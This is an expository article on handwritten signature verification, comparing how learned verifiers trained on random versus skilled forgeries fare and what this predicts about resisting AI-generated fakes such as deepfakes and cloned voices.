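# Skilled Signature Forgery as a Model for How Learned Verifiers Withstand AI-Generated Forgeries

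## How signature verification works and what counts as a forgery

Signature verification is the task of deciding whether the person named by a signature wrote it. It is a form of biometrics, which recognises people by physical traits, such as fingerprints, or by practised behaviours, such as signing. Researchers have worked on automating the task since the 1970s, and it still matters because people still sign contracts, cheques and forms. *Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira, 2015), a review of the field, distinguishes verification from identification. A verification system checks a sample against the one identity claimed for it, while an identification system searches everyone it has on file. A verifier scores a sample and accepts it as genuine or rejects it, and nearly all current verifiers learn to do this from examples.

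Researchers test a signature verifier separately against impostors who have never seen the target's signature and forgers who have practised copying it, because a verifier can do well against impostors and badly against forgers. Generative models now produce fake signatures, voices, identity documents and prose, which learned verifiers have to reject. It is an open question whether the experience with human forgers predicts how well those verifiers will do.

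### Images and pen movements

An offline verifier works on a scanned image of a signature on paper, which does not record the pen's movement. An online verifier works on a recording of the signing itself. A tablet, phone or digitising pad captures the pen's position over time and, on some devices, its pressure and angle. According to Yilmaz and Öztürk (2025), in *Vanilla Convolutional Neural Network Is All You Need*, this extra information makes forgeries easier to detect online. A forger can study the shape of a signature from a photocopy, but not the rhythm in which it was written.

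### One signature from enrolment to decision

Suppose a bank enrols a new customer and keeps a few of her genuine signatures as reference samples. Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2017) point out in *Learning Features for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a new user may give only three or five. That is too few to cover the full range of variation in one person's signature.

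To check the signature on a customer's cheque, the 2017 system from Hafemann and colleagues first cleans the scanned image. It centres the ink on a blank canvas, removes the background and resizes the picture to 150 by 220 pixels. A convolutional neural network, which passes the same small filters over every part of an image, then converts the picture into 2,048 numbers that describe it. This step is called feature extraction. Hafemann and colleagues had trained the network on the signatures of 531 other people, in the simplest version by making it name the writer of each one. They then discarded the naming layer and kept the numbers that fed into it. The method relies on the assumption that the features that distinguish those 531 people from one another will also distinguish the customer from everybody else.

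A small classifier used only for this customer scores the new signature. The classifier is a support vector machine, which places a boundary between two groups of points, here her reference samples and a collection of other people's genuine signatures. The further the new signature lies on her side of the boundary, the higher its score. The system then compares the score with a threshold, and the bank pays or refuses the cheque accordingly. The threshold may be the same for every customer (global) or specific to each one.

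An online verifier can manage without a personal classifier and simply measure distances. The one that Li and Yang (2026), in *Online Signature Verification Using Augmented Path Signature and T-Mamba*, built keeps five reference samples per person. A neural network turns each signature into a sequence of feature vectors, and a procedure called dynamic time warping stretches and squeezes one sequence in time until it lines up as well as possible with another. The mismatch that remains is the distance between them. For a new signature Y the score is

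s(Y) = (average distance to the references + smallest distance to any reference) / √D

where D is the average distance among the references themselves. A person whose own signatures vary a good deal has a large D, and so gets more leeway. Li and Yang accept Y when the score is at or below the threshold, so here a low score means genuine, whereas in the 2017 system a high one did. The direction of the scale is only a convention, though a nuisance for anyone reading several papers side by side.

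### One classifier each, or one for everybody

A writer-dependent system trains a separate classifier for each person, while a writer-independent system uses one classifier for everyone, which decides whether the same person wrote two signatures. Its input is usually the absolute difference between each number in one signature's feature list and the matching number in the other's. If the reference signature's list begins 3, 7, 2 and the new signature's begins 4, 7, 5, the classifier receives 1, 0, 3. It is trained on many such sets of differences, each labeled as coming from one writer or two.

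A writer-independent system can be trained on signatures from people who are not customers, so the bank can enrol someone new without further training, in principle with a single reference sample. According to *A Prototypical Signature Approach for Writer-Independent Offline Signature Verification* (de Moura, Sabourin and Cruz, 2026), writer-dependent systems generally perform better but require training and maintaining another model for each user. Some designers combine the two, starting a new user on the shared classifier and switching to a personal one once the system has collected enough genuine signatures.

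### What the forger knows

Researchers usually sort forgeries by how much the forger knew about the target. A random forgery requires no such knowledge, because the impostor claims to be the target but signs with his own signature. He is therefore also called a zero-effort impostor. Researchers seldom need to stage random forgeries, since they can take someone else's genuine signature and label it with the target's name.

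In a simple forgery, the forger knows the customer's name but has never seen her signature. The forgery may still be fairly close if she signs with her full name. Other authors call this a blind forgery, and many omit the category, using only random and skilled forgeries. Gonzalez-Garcia, Tolosana and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to Presentation Attacks in Signature Biometrics and Recent Advances*, knew of no public online dataset that contains simple forgeries.

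A skilled forgery is made by someone who has seen the customer's signature and has usually practised it. "Skilled" refers more to this knowledge and practice than to talent. Researchers build the public datasets by giving volunteers genuine signatures to imitate, and Hafemann and colleagues note in their review that these volunteers are not expert forgers. Published error rates on skilled forgeries therefore probably understate how often a determined professional could succeed.

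Skilled forgeries are further divided by what the forger saw. A static forgery is made from an image of the finished signature. A dynamic forgery is made by someone who has also seen the customer sign, either in person or on video. Finer distinctions depend on how the forger trained and whether he traced. Whether the forger saw the signing matters most for online verifiers, because an image doesn't directly record speed or pressure. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore advise people who sign with a finger on a phone to guard against onlookers.

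### Counting the errors

A verifier's false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine signatures it rejects, and its false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of forgeries it accepts. The FAR means little without knowing what kind of forgeries were tested. Hafemann and colleagues report separate FARs for random and skilled forgeries.

In an invented example, a verifier scores signatures, with a high score meaning genuine, and accepts any signature that scores at or above a threshold. Ten genuine signatures score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.76, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.45. Ten skilled forgeries score 0.72, 0.62, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.36, 0.30, 0.24, 0.17 and 0.09.

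| Threshold | Genuine signatures rejected | FRR | Skilled forgeries accepted | FAR (skilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 10% | 0.72, 0.62, 0.55 | 30% |
| 0.60 | 0.58, 0.45 | 20% | 0.72, 0.62 | 20% |

Raising the threshold rejects one more forgery but also one more genuine signature. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error here, because the two sets of scores overlap. At a threshold of 0.60, both error rates are 20%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. Researchers like the EER because it summarizes the trade-off in one number that does not depend on anyone's choice of threshold.

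The EER depends on the forgeries used in the test. Suppose ten random forgeries all score below 0.40. With a threshold of 0.42, the verifier accepts every genuine signature and rejects every random forgery, so its EER is zero. At the same threshold, it accepts four of the ten skilled forgeries.

To find an EER, researchers adjust the threshold using the correct labels. Li and Yang do this separately for each writer, and Hafemann and colleagues report EERs both with user-specific thresholds and with one global threshold. Finding the best threshold for an individual requires forgeries of that individual's signature, so an EER with user-specific thresholds is a fair way to compare verifiers in a laboratory but an optimistic estimate of the error rate a bank would see.

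### Why skilled forgeries are scarce

A bank has genuine signatures from all its customers but forgeries for almost none of them. Nobody has tried to forge most people's signatures, and where a forger has succeeded, the bank may never have found out. Research datasets contain far more forgeries. GPDS-960, which is widely used, has 24 genuine signatures and 30 forgeries for each of 881 people, but only because its makers asked volunteers for them. An institution can save the forgery attempts it catches, and Hafemann and colleagues accept these in their review as realistic training data for a writer-independent classifier. These forgeries do not help train a personal classifier for a customer whom nobody has yet targeted.

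Developers rarely have real forgeries to train on, de Moura and colleagues explain, so they usually substitute random forgeries, using the genuine signatures of other users as negative examples. Such a training set contains no attempts to imitate the customer's signature. A few researchers have tried to avoid negative examples by training a one-class model, which learns only what the customer's genuine signatures look like. In theory, that fits the bank's situation better, but a handful of reference samples gives the model very little to learn from.

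### Forgeries from software

Forgeries can also come from a deep generative model or another synthesis algorithm, and these are called generative forgeries. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines a deep generative model as a neural network that learns the probability distribution of data such as images, text or audio so that it can generate new, similar examples. Three designs are common. A generative adversarial network (GAN), as described in *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* (2025), has a generator that turns random numbers into samples and learns to fool a discriminator, which learns to tell those samples from real ones. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses data into a simple distribution and a decoder that turns draws from that distribution back into data. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) defines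 a diffusion model as one that gradually transforms random noise into meaningful content.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) mentions stop signs that a vision system classified as speed limit signs. An adversarial example aimed at a verifier is an optimised forgery. The attacker adjusts the fake using the scores, decisions or gradients (the directions in which small changes to the input move the score most) of the verifier or a substitute model. An attacker can also optimise a generated fake, so one sample may be both a generative and an optimised forgery.

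Software also changes where a forgery can enter the system. A presentation attack happens at the sensor. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a presentation to the capture device that aims to interfere with the system's operation. Familiar examples use a mask or a gummy finger, artefacts that a sensor can sometimes detect. A skilled signature forger uses no such artefact and signs with the pen as the customer would, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues class as mimicry.

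In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and supplies a file directly to the system. iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a preview of a European technical specification from November 2024, describes the attack as replacing the user's original sample with another before feature extraction. Someone who prints a generated signature on a cheque and lets the bank scan it is attacking at the sensor, which is called a presentation attack, while someone who swaps the scanned file is injecting. Nobody has to write an injected signature with a pen, even if it is an online signature. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, presentation attacks are generally manual and small in scale, whereas an attacker who finds a way to inject data can repeat the attack at volume.

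## What the comparison predicts, and why a verifier can miss forgeries it was not trained on

Banks and many other users of learned verifiers have few examples of the forgeries they will face. This suggests an argument with two premises. The first is that a verifier's error rate on one type of forgery does not bound its error rate on another, so a verifier that rejects nearly every random forgery may still accept most skilled ones. The second is that AI-generated forgeries differ from the fakes used in training in the same way that skilled forgeries differ from random ones. If both premises hold, testing a verifier on fakes like those it was trained on overstates how well it will withstand new ones.

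For a detector of cloned voices, a genuine sample is a recording of a real speaker. For an answer checker, a learned model that scores another model's output, it is a correct answer. The argument applies to any verifier that learned from genuine samples and some fakes, and later receives fakes from a different source.

### What would refute the argument

A verifier can reject almost all random forgeries and still accept many skilled ones. Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019), in *Meta-learning for fast classifier adaptation to new users of Signature Verification systems*, tested a verifier trained without skilled forgeries, and it accepted 0.03% of random forgeries and 24.67% of skilled ones. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* lists a spoof acceptance rate for phones separately from the false acceptance rate. One example doesn't show how often this happens. The premise would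 fail in practice if, across many verifiers, the error on random forgeries predicted the error on skilled ones closely enough for a bank to rely on it.

The likeness between generative and skilled forgeries is more doubtful. A skilled forger copies the shape of the signature, which is what gives a random forgery away. He still makes errors, perhaps a hesitant line, but these were absent from the random forgeries used to train the verifier. Generated forgeries fit this pattern if they match genuine samples where the training fakes fell short, but have flaws elsewhere. They may instead have the same flaws as the training fakes, in which case the verifier will reject them just as readily. Or they may have no detectable flaws, in which case retraining won't help, whereas it does help against skilled forgeries. Either finding would show that the likeness doesn't hold for that verifier.

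Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, worked out how to separate these possibilities for fake speech. Write E(A→B) for the equal error rate of a detector trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B. When a detector moves from its own dataset D to a new one, D′, its error rises by

E(D→D′) − E(D→D) = [E(D′→D′) − E(D→D)] + [E(D→D′) − E(D′→D′)]

The left bracket is the "hardness" of the new data, meaning how much worse a detector does there even after training on it. The right bracket is the "difference", the part of the error that training on the new data would remove.

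Müller and colleagues trained four detectors on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech, and tested them on web clips of politicians and other public figures. The equal error rate (EER) rose by 30 to 78 percentage points, almost entirely because the new fakes differed from those in the training data, not because they were better made.

This result supports the idea that new fakes have flaws in new places, but it doesn't fit the idea of a generator as a more talented forger. The genuine speech in the web clips also differs from the training set, so the result can't be attributed to the forgeries alone. Difference from the training set still added 10 to 16 points when Müller and colleagues kept the same speech synthesisers and tested on audio that had passed through telephone systems.

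The conclusion would be wrong if verifiers scored about as well on new fakes as on familiar ones. In face recognition, *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) reports that detectors validated on one generation of attacks "routinely underperform on the next", though this is a general remark about the field rather than a measurement.

No published work appears to make the whole comparison. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020) comes close by treating media forensics, biometric spoof detection and deepfake detection as related research areas, but it deals with faces. Other studies have tested human and synthetic forgeries side by side, but only for handwriting. The argument here therefore draws on separate studies, most of which addressed other questions.

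### What a classifier learns from two sets of samples

Suppose a verifier gives each sample x a score s between 0 and 1, and developers train it on equal numbers of genuine samples and forgeries. Let g(x) be the density of genuine samples at x, that is, how thickly they cluster there, and let f(x) be the density of the training forgeries. The usual training loss penalises low scores on genuine samples and high scores on forgeries. Up to a constant factor, the average penalty at x is

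−g(x) log s − f(x) log(1 − s)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives g(x)/s = f(x)/(1 − s), and so the best score is

s = g(x) / (g(x) + f(x))

This score depends only on the ratio g(x)/f(x). Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the same result for the general task of recognising inputs unlike those a model is meant to handle. The result describes a perfect classifier with unlimited data, and they caution that real classifiers may approach this ideal very slowly.

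The formula's ratio compares genuine samples only with the training forgeries, so a sample unlike the customer's signatures will score high if it is even less like those forgeries. Also, where g(x) and f(x) are both zero, the penalty is zero whatever the score, so training does not constrain the verifier there. The score then depends on how the model happens to extend the pattern it learned elsewhere.

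A verifier's decisions on inputs unlike its training data are often confident. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a common type of neural network almost always gives high-confidence outputs far from its training data.

Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, measured how much of this empty space biometric verifiers accept. They rebuilt verifiers for gait, touchscreen swipes, faces and voices, using four kinds of classifier for each, and fed them a million random lists of feature values. In 9 of the 16 combinations, the average share of random lists accepted was higher than the verifier's EER. One system with an EER of 3% accepted 78% of them. An attacker who could inject feature lists into that system would need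 fewer than two attempts on average to be accepted, and would not need to know anything about the target's face, voice or movements.

### A worked example with two features

A hypothetical verifier measures only the shape of a signature and the shakiness of its line, each scored relative to the customer's average. Her genuine signatures therefore centre on (0, 0). Random forgeries centre on (6, 0), because an impostor who writes his own signature gets the shape wrong but writes fluently. Skilled forgeries centre on (0, 3), with the right shape but a shaky line. In each group, the two features vary independently with a variance of 1.

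For a verifier trained on random forgeries, the ratio g/f is exp(18 − 6 × shape), a shifted version of the exp(2mx) that *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) gives for two bell curves of unit variance centred on m and −m. Line quality cancels out because it has the same distribution in both groups. The ratio equals 1 at a shape of 3, so the best rule is to accept any signature with a shape below 3. For a verifier trained on skilled forgeries, shape cancels out and the ratio is exp(4.5 − 3 × quality). The best rule is then to accept any signature with a line quality below 1.5.

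| Rule for accepting | Genuine rejected (FRR) | Random accepted (FAR) | Skilled accepted (FAR) | Input at (−6, −6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape below 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% | accepted |
| Line quality below 1.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% | accepted |
| Both conditions | 6.8% | 0.1% | 6.7% | accepted |

The verifier trained on random forgeries performs very well against them but fails against skilled ones. A typical skilled forgery, at (0, 3), would be unusual as a genuine signature from this customer but far more unusual as a random forgery, so the ratio at that point is about 66 million to one in favour of genuine.

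The split between hardness and difference that Müller and colleagues use also applies to the example. Moving from random to skilled forgeries raises the shape rule's EER from 0.1% to 50%, because shape alone doesn't distinguish skilled forgeries from genuine signatures. Only about 6.5 points of that rise come from hardness, and the other 43 come from difference. Even a skilled human forger may therefore succeed mostly by making a kind of mistake that the verifier was not trained to detect. So the lack of hardness in the speech results is a weaker objection to the comparison than it first seems.

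Applying both rules closes both gaps and adds few false rejections. The verifier still accepts an input at (−6, −6), which is meaningless as a signature and lies more than eight standard deviations from the customer's average. A single classifier trained on an even mixture of the two forgery types would accept it too, with a ratio of about 12 billion to one in favour of genuine. An attacker who can query the verifier can search for regions where it makes this error.

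### Learning from genuine samples alone

A one-class model needs no forgeries for training. In the example, the ideal one-class model accepts everything within a certain distance of (0, 0), so it rejects the meaningless input. With a distance limit of 3, it rejects 1.1% of genuine signatures and almost all random forgeries, but it accepts 43% of skilled ones. Lowering the limit to 1.73 reduces that to 6.7%, the same as with the two rules combined, but the model then rejects 22% of genuine signatures, compared with 6.8% for the two rules.

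The one-class model produces more false rejections because it rejects deviations in every direction. It turns the customer away for an unusually smooth line, which the two rules never do. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking samples by their genuine density is equivalent to using an ideal classifier trained against uniform noise. A one-class model is therefore implicitly trained against fakes spread evenly over every possible input, hardly any of which resemble a careful imitation.

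The example favors the one-class model by assuming that it knows the exact distribution of the customer's signatures. A real system has to estimate that distribution from a handful of reference signatures, and Hafemann and colleagues suggest this may be why one-class verifiers have done worse than those trained on random forgeries. In the results they collected for their earlier review, a one-class support vector machine rejected 12.5% of genuine signatures in the GPDS data and accepted 19.4% of skilled forgeries. The corresponding error rates for a two-class one were 3.94% and 3.53%. Both used 12 reference signatures, but they worked from different features, and the network used for the better result had also been trained on other people's skilled forgeries, so the gap can't all be attributed to one-class training.

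In a closer comparison, the 2019 study by Hafemann and colleagues used a shared network that adapts to each new customer in a few steps, using only that customer's genuine signatures. When the shared network was trained on genuine signatures alone, the EER on skilled forgeries was 14.15%. When its training also used forgeries of 531 other people's signatures, the EER was 3.48%. Hafemann and colleagues call both versions one-class, but the second was more accurate because forgeries were used in its training. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2019), Li, Viscardi and Hollis trained a variational autoencoder on genuine signatures, and classifiers using its output reached only about 63% accuracy.

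Developers can also add artificial noise around the target's own samples and label it as an impostor's. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the acceptance rate for random feature lists fell below the ordinary false acceptance rate in 15 of their 16 combinations, with little effect on the other errors. In the two-feature example, this training would make the verifier reject (−6, −6). It would help less at (0, 3), where skilled forgeries overlap with genuine signatures, because the noise is not especially likely to resemble shaky lines.

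### Four predictions for other verifiers

If this mechanism is at work outside signatures, low error on easy fakes should be only weak evidence of low error on hard ones. Besides the two-feature example, a statistical result supports this prediction. In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) found that when two groups lie far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly while estimating the ratio between their densities badly. In a one-dimensional test with 10,000 samples, the fitted ratio was far from the true one, and steady improvements required exponentially more data. Two verifiers with the same near-zero error on crude fakes may therefore give quite different scores to samples that fall between those fakes and genuine items. A strong correlation between errors on easy and hard fakes, across many verifiers, would count against the prediction.

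The comparison also predicts that a verifier trained on hard fakes can miss easy ones. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, start from the opposite idea, that a model able to recognise hard samples can also handle simpler ones. They made hard training samples by reconstructing audio with a diffusion model, and this significantly reduced the average equal error rate (EER).

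The two views are compatible if the hard fakes have the same flaw as the easy ones, only to a lesser degree. If the skilled forgeries in the example had been centred on (3, 0), halfway to the random ones, a rule learned from them would have accepted fewer than one random forgery in 100,000. If the flaws are unrelated, a rule learned from the hard fakes may not reject the easy ones. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Huang, Mao and Qian, 2025) reports that detectors trained on either of two speech datasets, DECR and FOR, failed on the other. The detector trained on DECR had an EER of 0.02% on DECR's test set and 65.06% on FOR, which is worse than guessing. The one trained on FOR had an EER of 0.38% on FOR's test set and 31.49% on DECR.

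Training on hard fakes should help most against fakes from the same source, just as training on skilled signatures taught the verifier about line quality and nothing else. But the help may extend to any fake with the same flaw, whatever software made it. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) describes a deepfake detector trained without any actual deepfakes. Its training set was 25,000 real images and 25,000 artificial fakes, made from real images with a generic blending method. Across unfamiliar datasets, it averaged 91.3% on a measure of how reliably a detector ranks real images above fake ones, where guessing gives 50%. It beat leading detectors trained on a standard deepfake collection, probably because many deepfakes also contain traces of blending.

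Finally, varied fakes should help more than a large number of one kind. Another 10,000 random forgeries would not change the shape rule, but a modest number of skilled ones would make the verifier use line quality too. Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, tested this on generated images by drawing a fixed number of training images from more and more generators. Detection improved with each increase, and it improved most on types of generator missing from the training data, even though all the added generators were latent diffusion models.

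Huang and colleagues found much the same for speech, where 2,500 samples from each of 16 generators did better overall than the same number of samples from fewer generators. But their results also complicate the prediction, because using more generators clearly raised accuracy at a fixed threshold but had a less consistent effect on the EER, which allows the threshold to move. Drawing on more collections of real speech, from which they also made the fakes, consistently lowered the EER. Varied generators may therefore do more to put scores on the right side of an existing threshold than to separate real speech from fake.

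## Signature verifiers trained with and without skilled forgeries

In the two-feature example, a verifier trained on random forgeries ignored line quality and accepted 99.9% of skilled forgeries. The failure should be milder in practice, because real forgers don't copy a signature's shape perfectly and real verifiers use thousands of features. The 2017 study by Hafemann and colleagues gives an idea of how much milder by comparing two versions of the same network, both trained on the same 531 writers but only one trained on skilled forgeries as well.

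### SigNet and SigNet-F

Hafemann and colleagues trained the networks on 531 of the 881 writers in the GPDS collection, used another 50 to choose settings, and treated the remaining 300 as the bank's customers. They also report results for the first 160 customers alone because earlier studies had used this subset, called GPDS-160.

The first network, SigNet, learned only from genuine signatures, and its task was to name the writer. For a signature X, its loss was

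L_c = −log P(correct writer | X)

which is large when the network gives the right name a low probability. Forgeries play no part in this loss.

SigNet-F has an extra output p, the estimated probability that the signature is a forgery, whoever the target is. With f = 1 for a forgery and f = 0 for a genuine signature, the loss for this output is

L_f = −f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p)

and the network minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

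L = (1 − f)(1 − λ) L_c + λ L_f

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The factor (1 − f) switches off the naming task for forgeries. Without it, the network has to label each forgery with the name of the person it imitates, which pushes genuine signatures and their forgeries closer together. Hafemann and colleagues also tested a version without this factor, and it performed very badly when λ was low.

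The best values of λ were close to 1, which put nearly all the weight on the forgery loss. This is partly because the naming loss starts out about nine times larger. But a network trained on the forgery loss alone did almost as well on the 50 validation writers, with an equal error rate (EER) of 1.08%, compared with 1.04% for training on both losses.

Hafemann and colleagues also tried a simpler way of using the forgeries. They gave each writer two classes, one for genuine signatures and one for forgeries, and trained the network to sort signatures into all 1,062 classes. This raised the EER on the validation writers to 4.10%, compared with 3.13% for the network trained without forgeries. They suggest that doubling the number of classes made the task much harder, particularly because a writer's genuine signatures and the forgeries of them have so much in common.

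After training, both networks only extract features for each customer's personal classifier. For GPDS-160, that classifier is trained on the customer's reference samples and 10,094 genuine signatures by other people. Neither the networks nor the classifiers are trained on skilled forgeries of a customer's signature. SigNet-F was trained on skilled forgeries, but only of non-customers' signatures, which a bank could get from a research dataset.

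### What the skilled forgeries were worth

With 12 reference samples per customer, SigNet-F accepted 0.02% of random forgeries and 3.66% of skilled ones on GPDS-160, and it rejected 3.59% of genuine signatures. A skilled forger was therefore about 180 times as likely to succeed as a random forger, who simply signs his own name, even though the network had been trained on thousands of skilled forgeries.

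The study doesn't give the same breakdown for SigNet on GPDS, but it reports both networks' EERs on skilled forgeries for GPDS and three other collections. The other three are MCYT, with 75 writers, CEDAR, with 55, and the Brazilian PUC-PR collection, which has forgeries for 60.

| Test collection | Reference samples | EER, SigNet | EER, SigNet-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPDS-160 | 5 | 3.23% | 2.41% |
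| GPDS-160 | 12 | 2.63% | 1.72% |
| GPDS-300 | 12 | 3.15% | 1.69% |
| MCYT | 10 | 2.87% | 3.00% |
| CEDAR | 12 | 4.76% | 4.63% |
| PUC-PR | 5 | 2.92% | 5.11% |
| PUC-PR | 30 | 2.01% | 3.44% |

Leaving out the skilled forgeries raised the EER on GPDS-160 by about half, from 1.72% to 2.63%, a much smaller loss of accuracy than in the two-feature example. SigNet still did far better than the best earlier verifier on those writers, which had an EER of 6.97%. This is probably because a network has to detect small habits of the hand to tell 531 writers apart, and forgers fail to copy some of them.

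These EERs are optimistic because they use the best threshold for each customer's test forgeries. Each customer's test set had only ten genuine signatures and ten skilled forgeries, so a well-placed threshold could often avoid every error. With one threshold for all customers, SigNet-F's EER on GPDS-160 was 3.61%, about twice as high as with per-customer thresholds.

Separate thresholds may also understate how much training on skilled forgeries helped. On the 50 validation writers, this training lowered the EER by 2.1 points with separate thresholds (from 3.13% to 1.04%) and by 3.4 points with a single threshold (from 5.93% to 2.51%). However, Hafemann and colleagues chose λ on those same writers, so both figures probably overstate SigNet-F's gains somewhat.

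### Forgeries from one collection and forgers from another

The benefit of training on skilled forgeries did not extend to the other collections. On MCYT and CEDAR, the differences between the two networks were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On PUC-PR, SigNet-F did clearly worse than the network trained without forgeries.

Hafemann and colleagues suggest that SigNet-F specialised in traits of the GPDS forgeries. Such traits depend on how the signatures were collected, for instance whether everyone used the same kind of pen and what instructions the forgers received. A shortage of forgers can hardly explain the specialisation, since 1,920 people contributed forgeries to GPDS.

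The forgery output can also work alone as a verifier. It classifies a signature without comparing it with a reference sample, so it can rely only on general signs of forgery, such as a limp stroke. It misclassified 2.21% of new signatures for the 531 training writers, but 14.37% for the 50 validation writers. Both groups come from GPDS, so even within one collection much of what it learned applied only to particular writers. Hafemann and colleagues conclude that the output is more useful for shaping the features during training than for making decisions.

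A verifier can also learn to detect forgeries from features unrelated to handwriting. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Supervised Diffusion Models for Handwritten Signature Verification via Ruin Reconstruction* that several verifiers have reported perfect scores on CEDAR, where the genuine signatures have gray backgrounds and the forgeries have white ones. A classifier that uses the background can achieve as low a training loss as one that uses the strokes, but it would be useless at a bank. Hafemann and colleagues removed the backgrounds before training, so this flaw probably doesn't affect their results.

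Zhang and colleagues also removed them, then tested how well their own verifier, SigDiffuser, transferred between collections in different scripts. After training on Bengali signatures, it had an EER of 1.58% on Bengali signatures and 12.44% on Hindi ones. A model trained on Hindi signatures had an EER of 2.59% on Hindi signatures.

The method Müller and colleagues used to split up the rise in error for fake speech also applies here. Of the 10.9-point rise, 1.0 point came from the Hindi data being harder and 9.9 from its differences from the Bengali data. Training on Hindi data could therefore have recovered most of the lost accuracy. But the genuine signatures changed along with the forgeries, so the result can't show how much of the 9.9 points came from changes in the forgers' habits.

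### A threshold set without skilled forgeries

SigNet-F's figure of 3.66% for skilled forgeries depends on a threshold that Hafemann and colleagues chose using skilled forgeries of the 50 validation writers. A bank with no skilled forgeries would have to set its threshold using genuine signatures and random forgeries instead.

The PUC-PR results come close to showing what would happen. Hafemann and colleagues had no validation writers for that collection, so they accepted any signature that scored above zero, the boundary each personal classifier had learned from its reference samples and random forgeries. SigNet's results were as follows.

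| Reference samples | Genuine rejected (FRR) | Random accepted (FAR) | Simple accepted (FAR) | Skilled accepted (FAR) | EER (skilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.63% | 0.00% | 0.35% | 7.17% | 2.92% |
| 15 | 1.22% | 0.02% | 0.43% | 10.70% | 2.07% |
| 30 | 0.23% | 0.02% | 0.67% | 12.62% | 2.01% |

The false acceptance rate (FAR) rises as the forger knows more. Knowing the customer's name raises it a little, and seeing her signature raises it a lot.

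More surprisingly, adding reference samples lowers the EER, so the scores separate genuine signatures from skilled forgeries better, yet the verifier accepts more skilled forgeries. A classifier with more references probably accepts a wider range of signatures, and the random forgeries are too far from the genuine signatures to limit that range. A bank that measured only false rejections and random forgeries would see customers turned away 20 times less often, with almost no increase in accepted random forgeries. It wouldn't notice that skilled forgers were succeeding 76% more often.

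At this boundary, SigNet-F with 30 references accepted fewer skilled forgeries (8.80%) but rejected 5.47% of genuine signatures. Its EER on PUC-PR was higher, so moving the threshold would not have made it the better verifier.

### Pen movements

Online verifiers have also had the opposite problem, doing relatively well on skilled forgeries and poorly on random ones. *DeepSign* (Tolosana, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2020) combined four existing databases with a new one to create DeepSignDB, the largest collection of online signatures at the time. It holds more than 70,000 signatures by 1,526 people, written on eight devices with a stylus or a finger. The paper set aside 442 of these people for testing.

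The same group had published an online verifier in 2018 that used a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. It compared two signatures and scored whether the same person had written both. With one reference sample, its EER was 6.8% on skilled forgeries and 5.4% on random ones, so an impostor gained little by imitating the target's signature.

Plain dynamic time warping, with no neural network, shows the more usual pattern of higher error on skilled forgeries than on random ones. On DeepSignDB's stylus signatures, its EER was 11.2% on skilled forgeries and 1.8% on random ones. The recurrent network had a lower EER on skilled forgeries, 8.5%, but did so much worse on random ones that Tolosana and colleagues left those results out of their table.

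Their new verifier combines the two methods. It represents each signature as 23 sequences, such as pen position, pressure and speed, aligns the two signatures with time warping, and passes the aligned sequences to a recurrent network. They developed it on about 309,000 comparisons. Half paired two genuine signatures by the same person, and half paired a genuine signature with a skilled or random forgery.

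| Writing tool | Reference samples | EER, skilled | EER, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylus | 1 | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Stylus | 4 | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| Finger | 1 | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Finger | 4 | 11.3% | 1.0% |

With a stylus, the combined verifier beat time warping on both types of forgery. *DeepSign* reports no experiment that separates the effect of alignment from the effect of training on both types. Alignment could plausibly help with random forgeries, because two unrelated signatures match badly even after the best alignment, and the network gets that mismatch as part of its input.

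The finger results come from the network trained on stylus signatures. The touchscreens recorded no pressure for finger signatures, so Tolosana and colleagues set the pressure sequences to zero. With one reference sample, switching from stylus to finger more than tripled the EER on skilled forgeries but raised the EER on random ones by only 0.3 points. Testing on random forgeries alone would have made the verifier seem to work about as well with a finger as with a stylus. The network also lost its lead over time warping on random forgeries, where time warping had an EER of 1.2%.

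### Two error rates but one threshold

When a verifier has an EER of 4.2% on skilled forgeries and 1.5% on random ones, the two figures come from different thresholds. At the threshold for skilled forgeries, the verifier rejects 4.2% of genuine signatures and accepts 4.2% of skilled forgeries. The threshold for random forgeries is looser, so the verifier rejects only 1.5% of genuine signatures but accepts more than 4.2% of skilled forgeries. A bank doesn't know in advance which type of forger it faces, so it has to choose one threshold for both.

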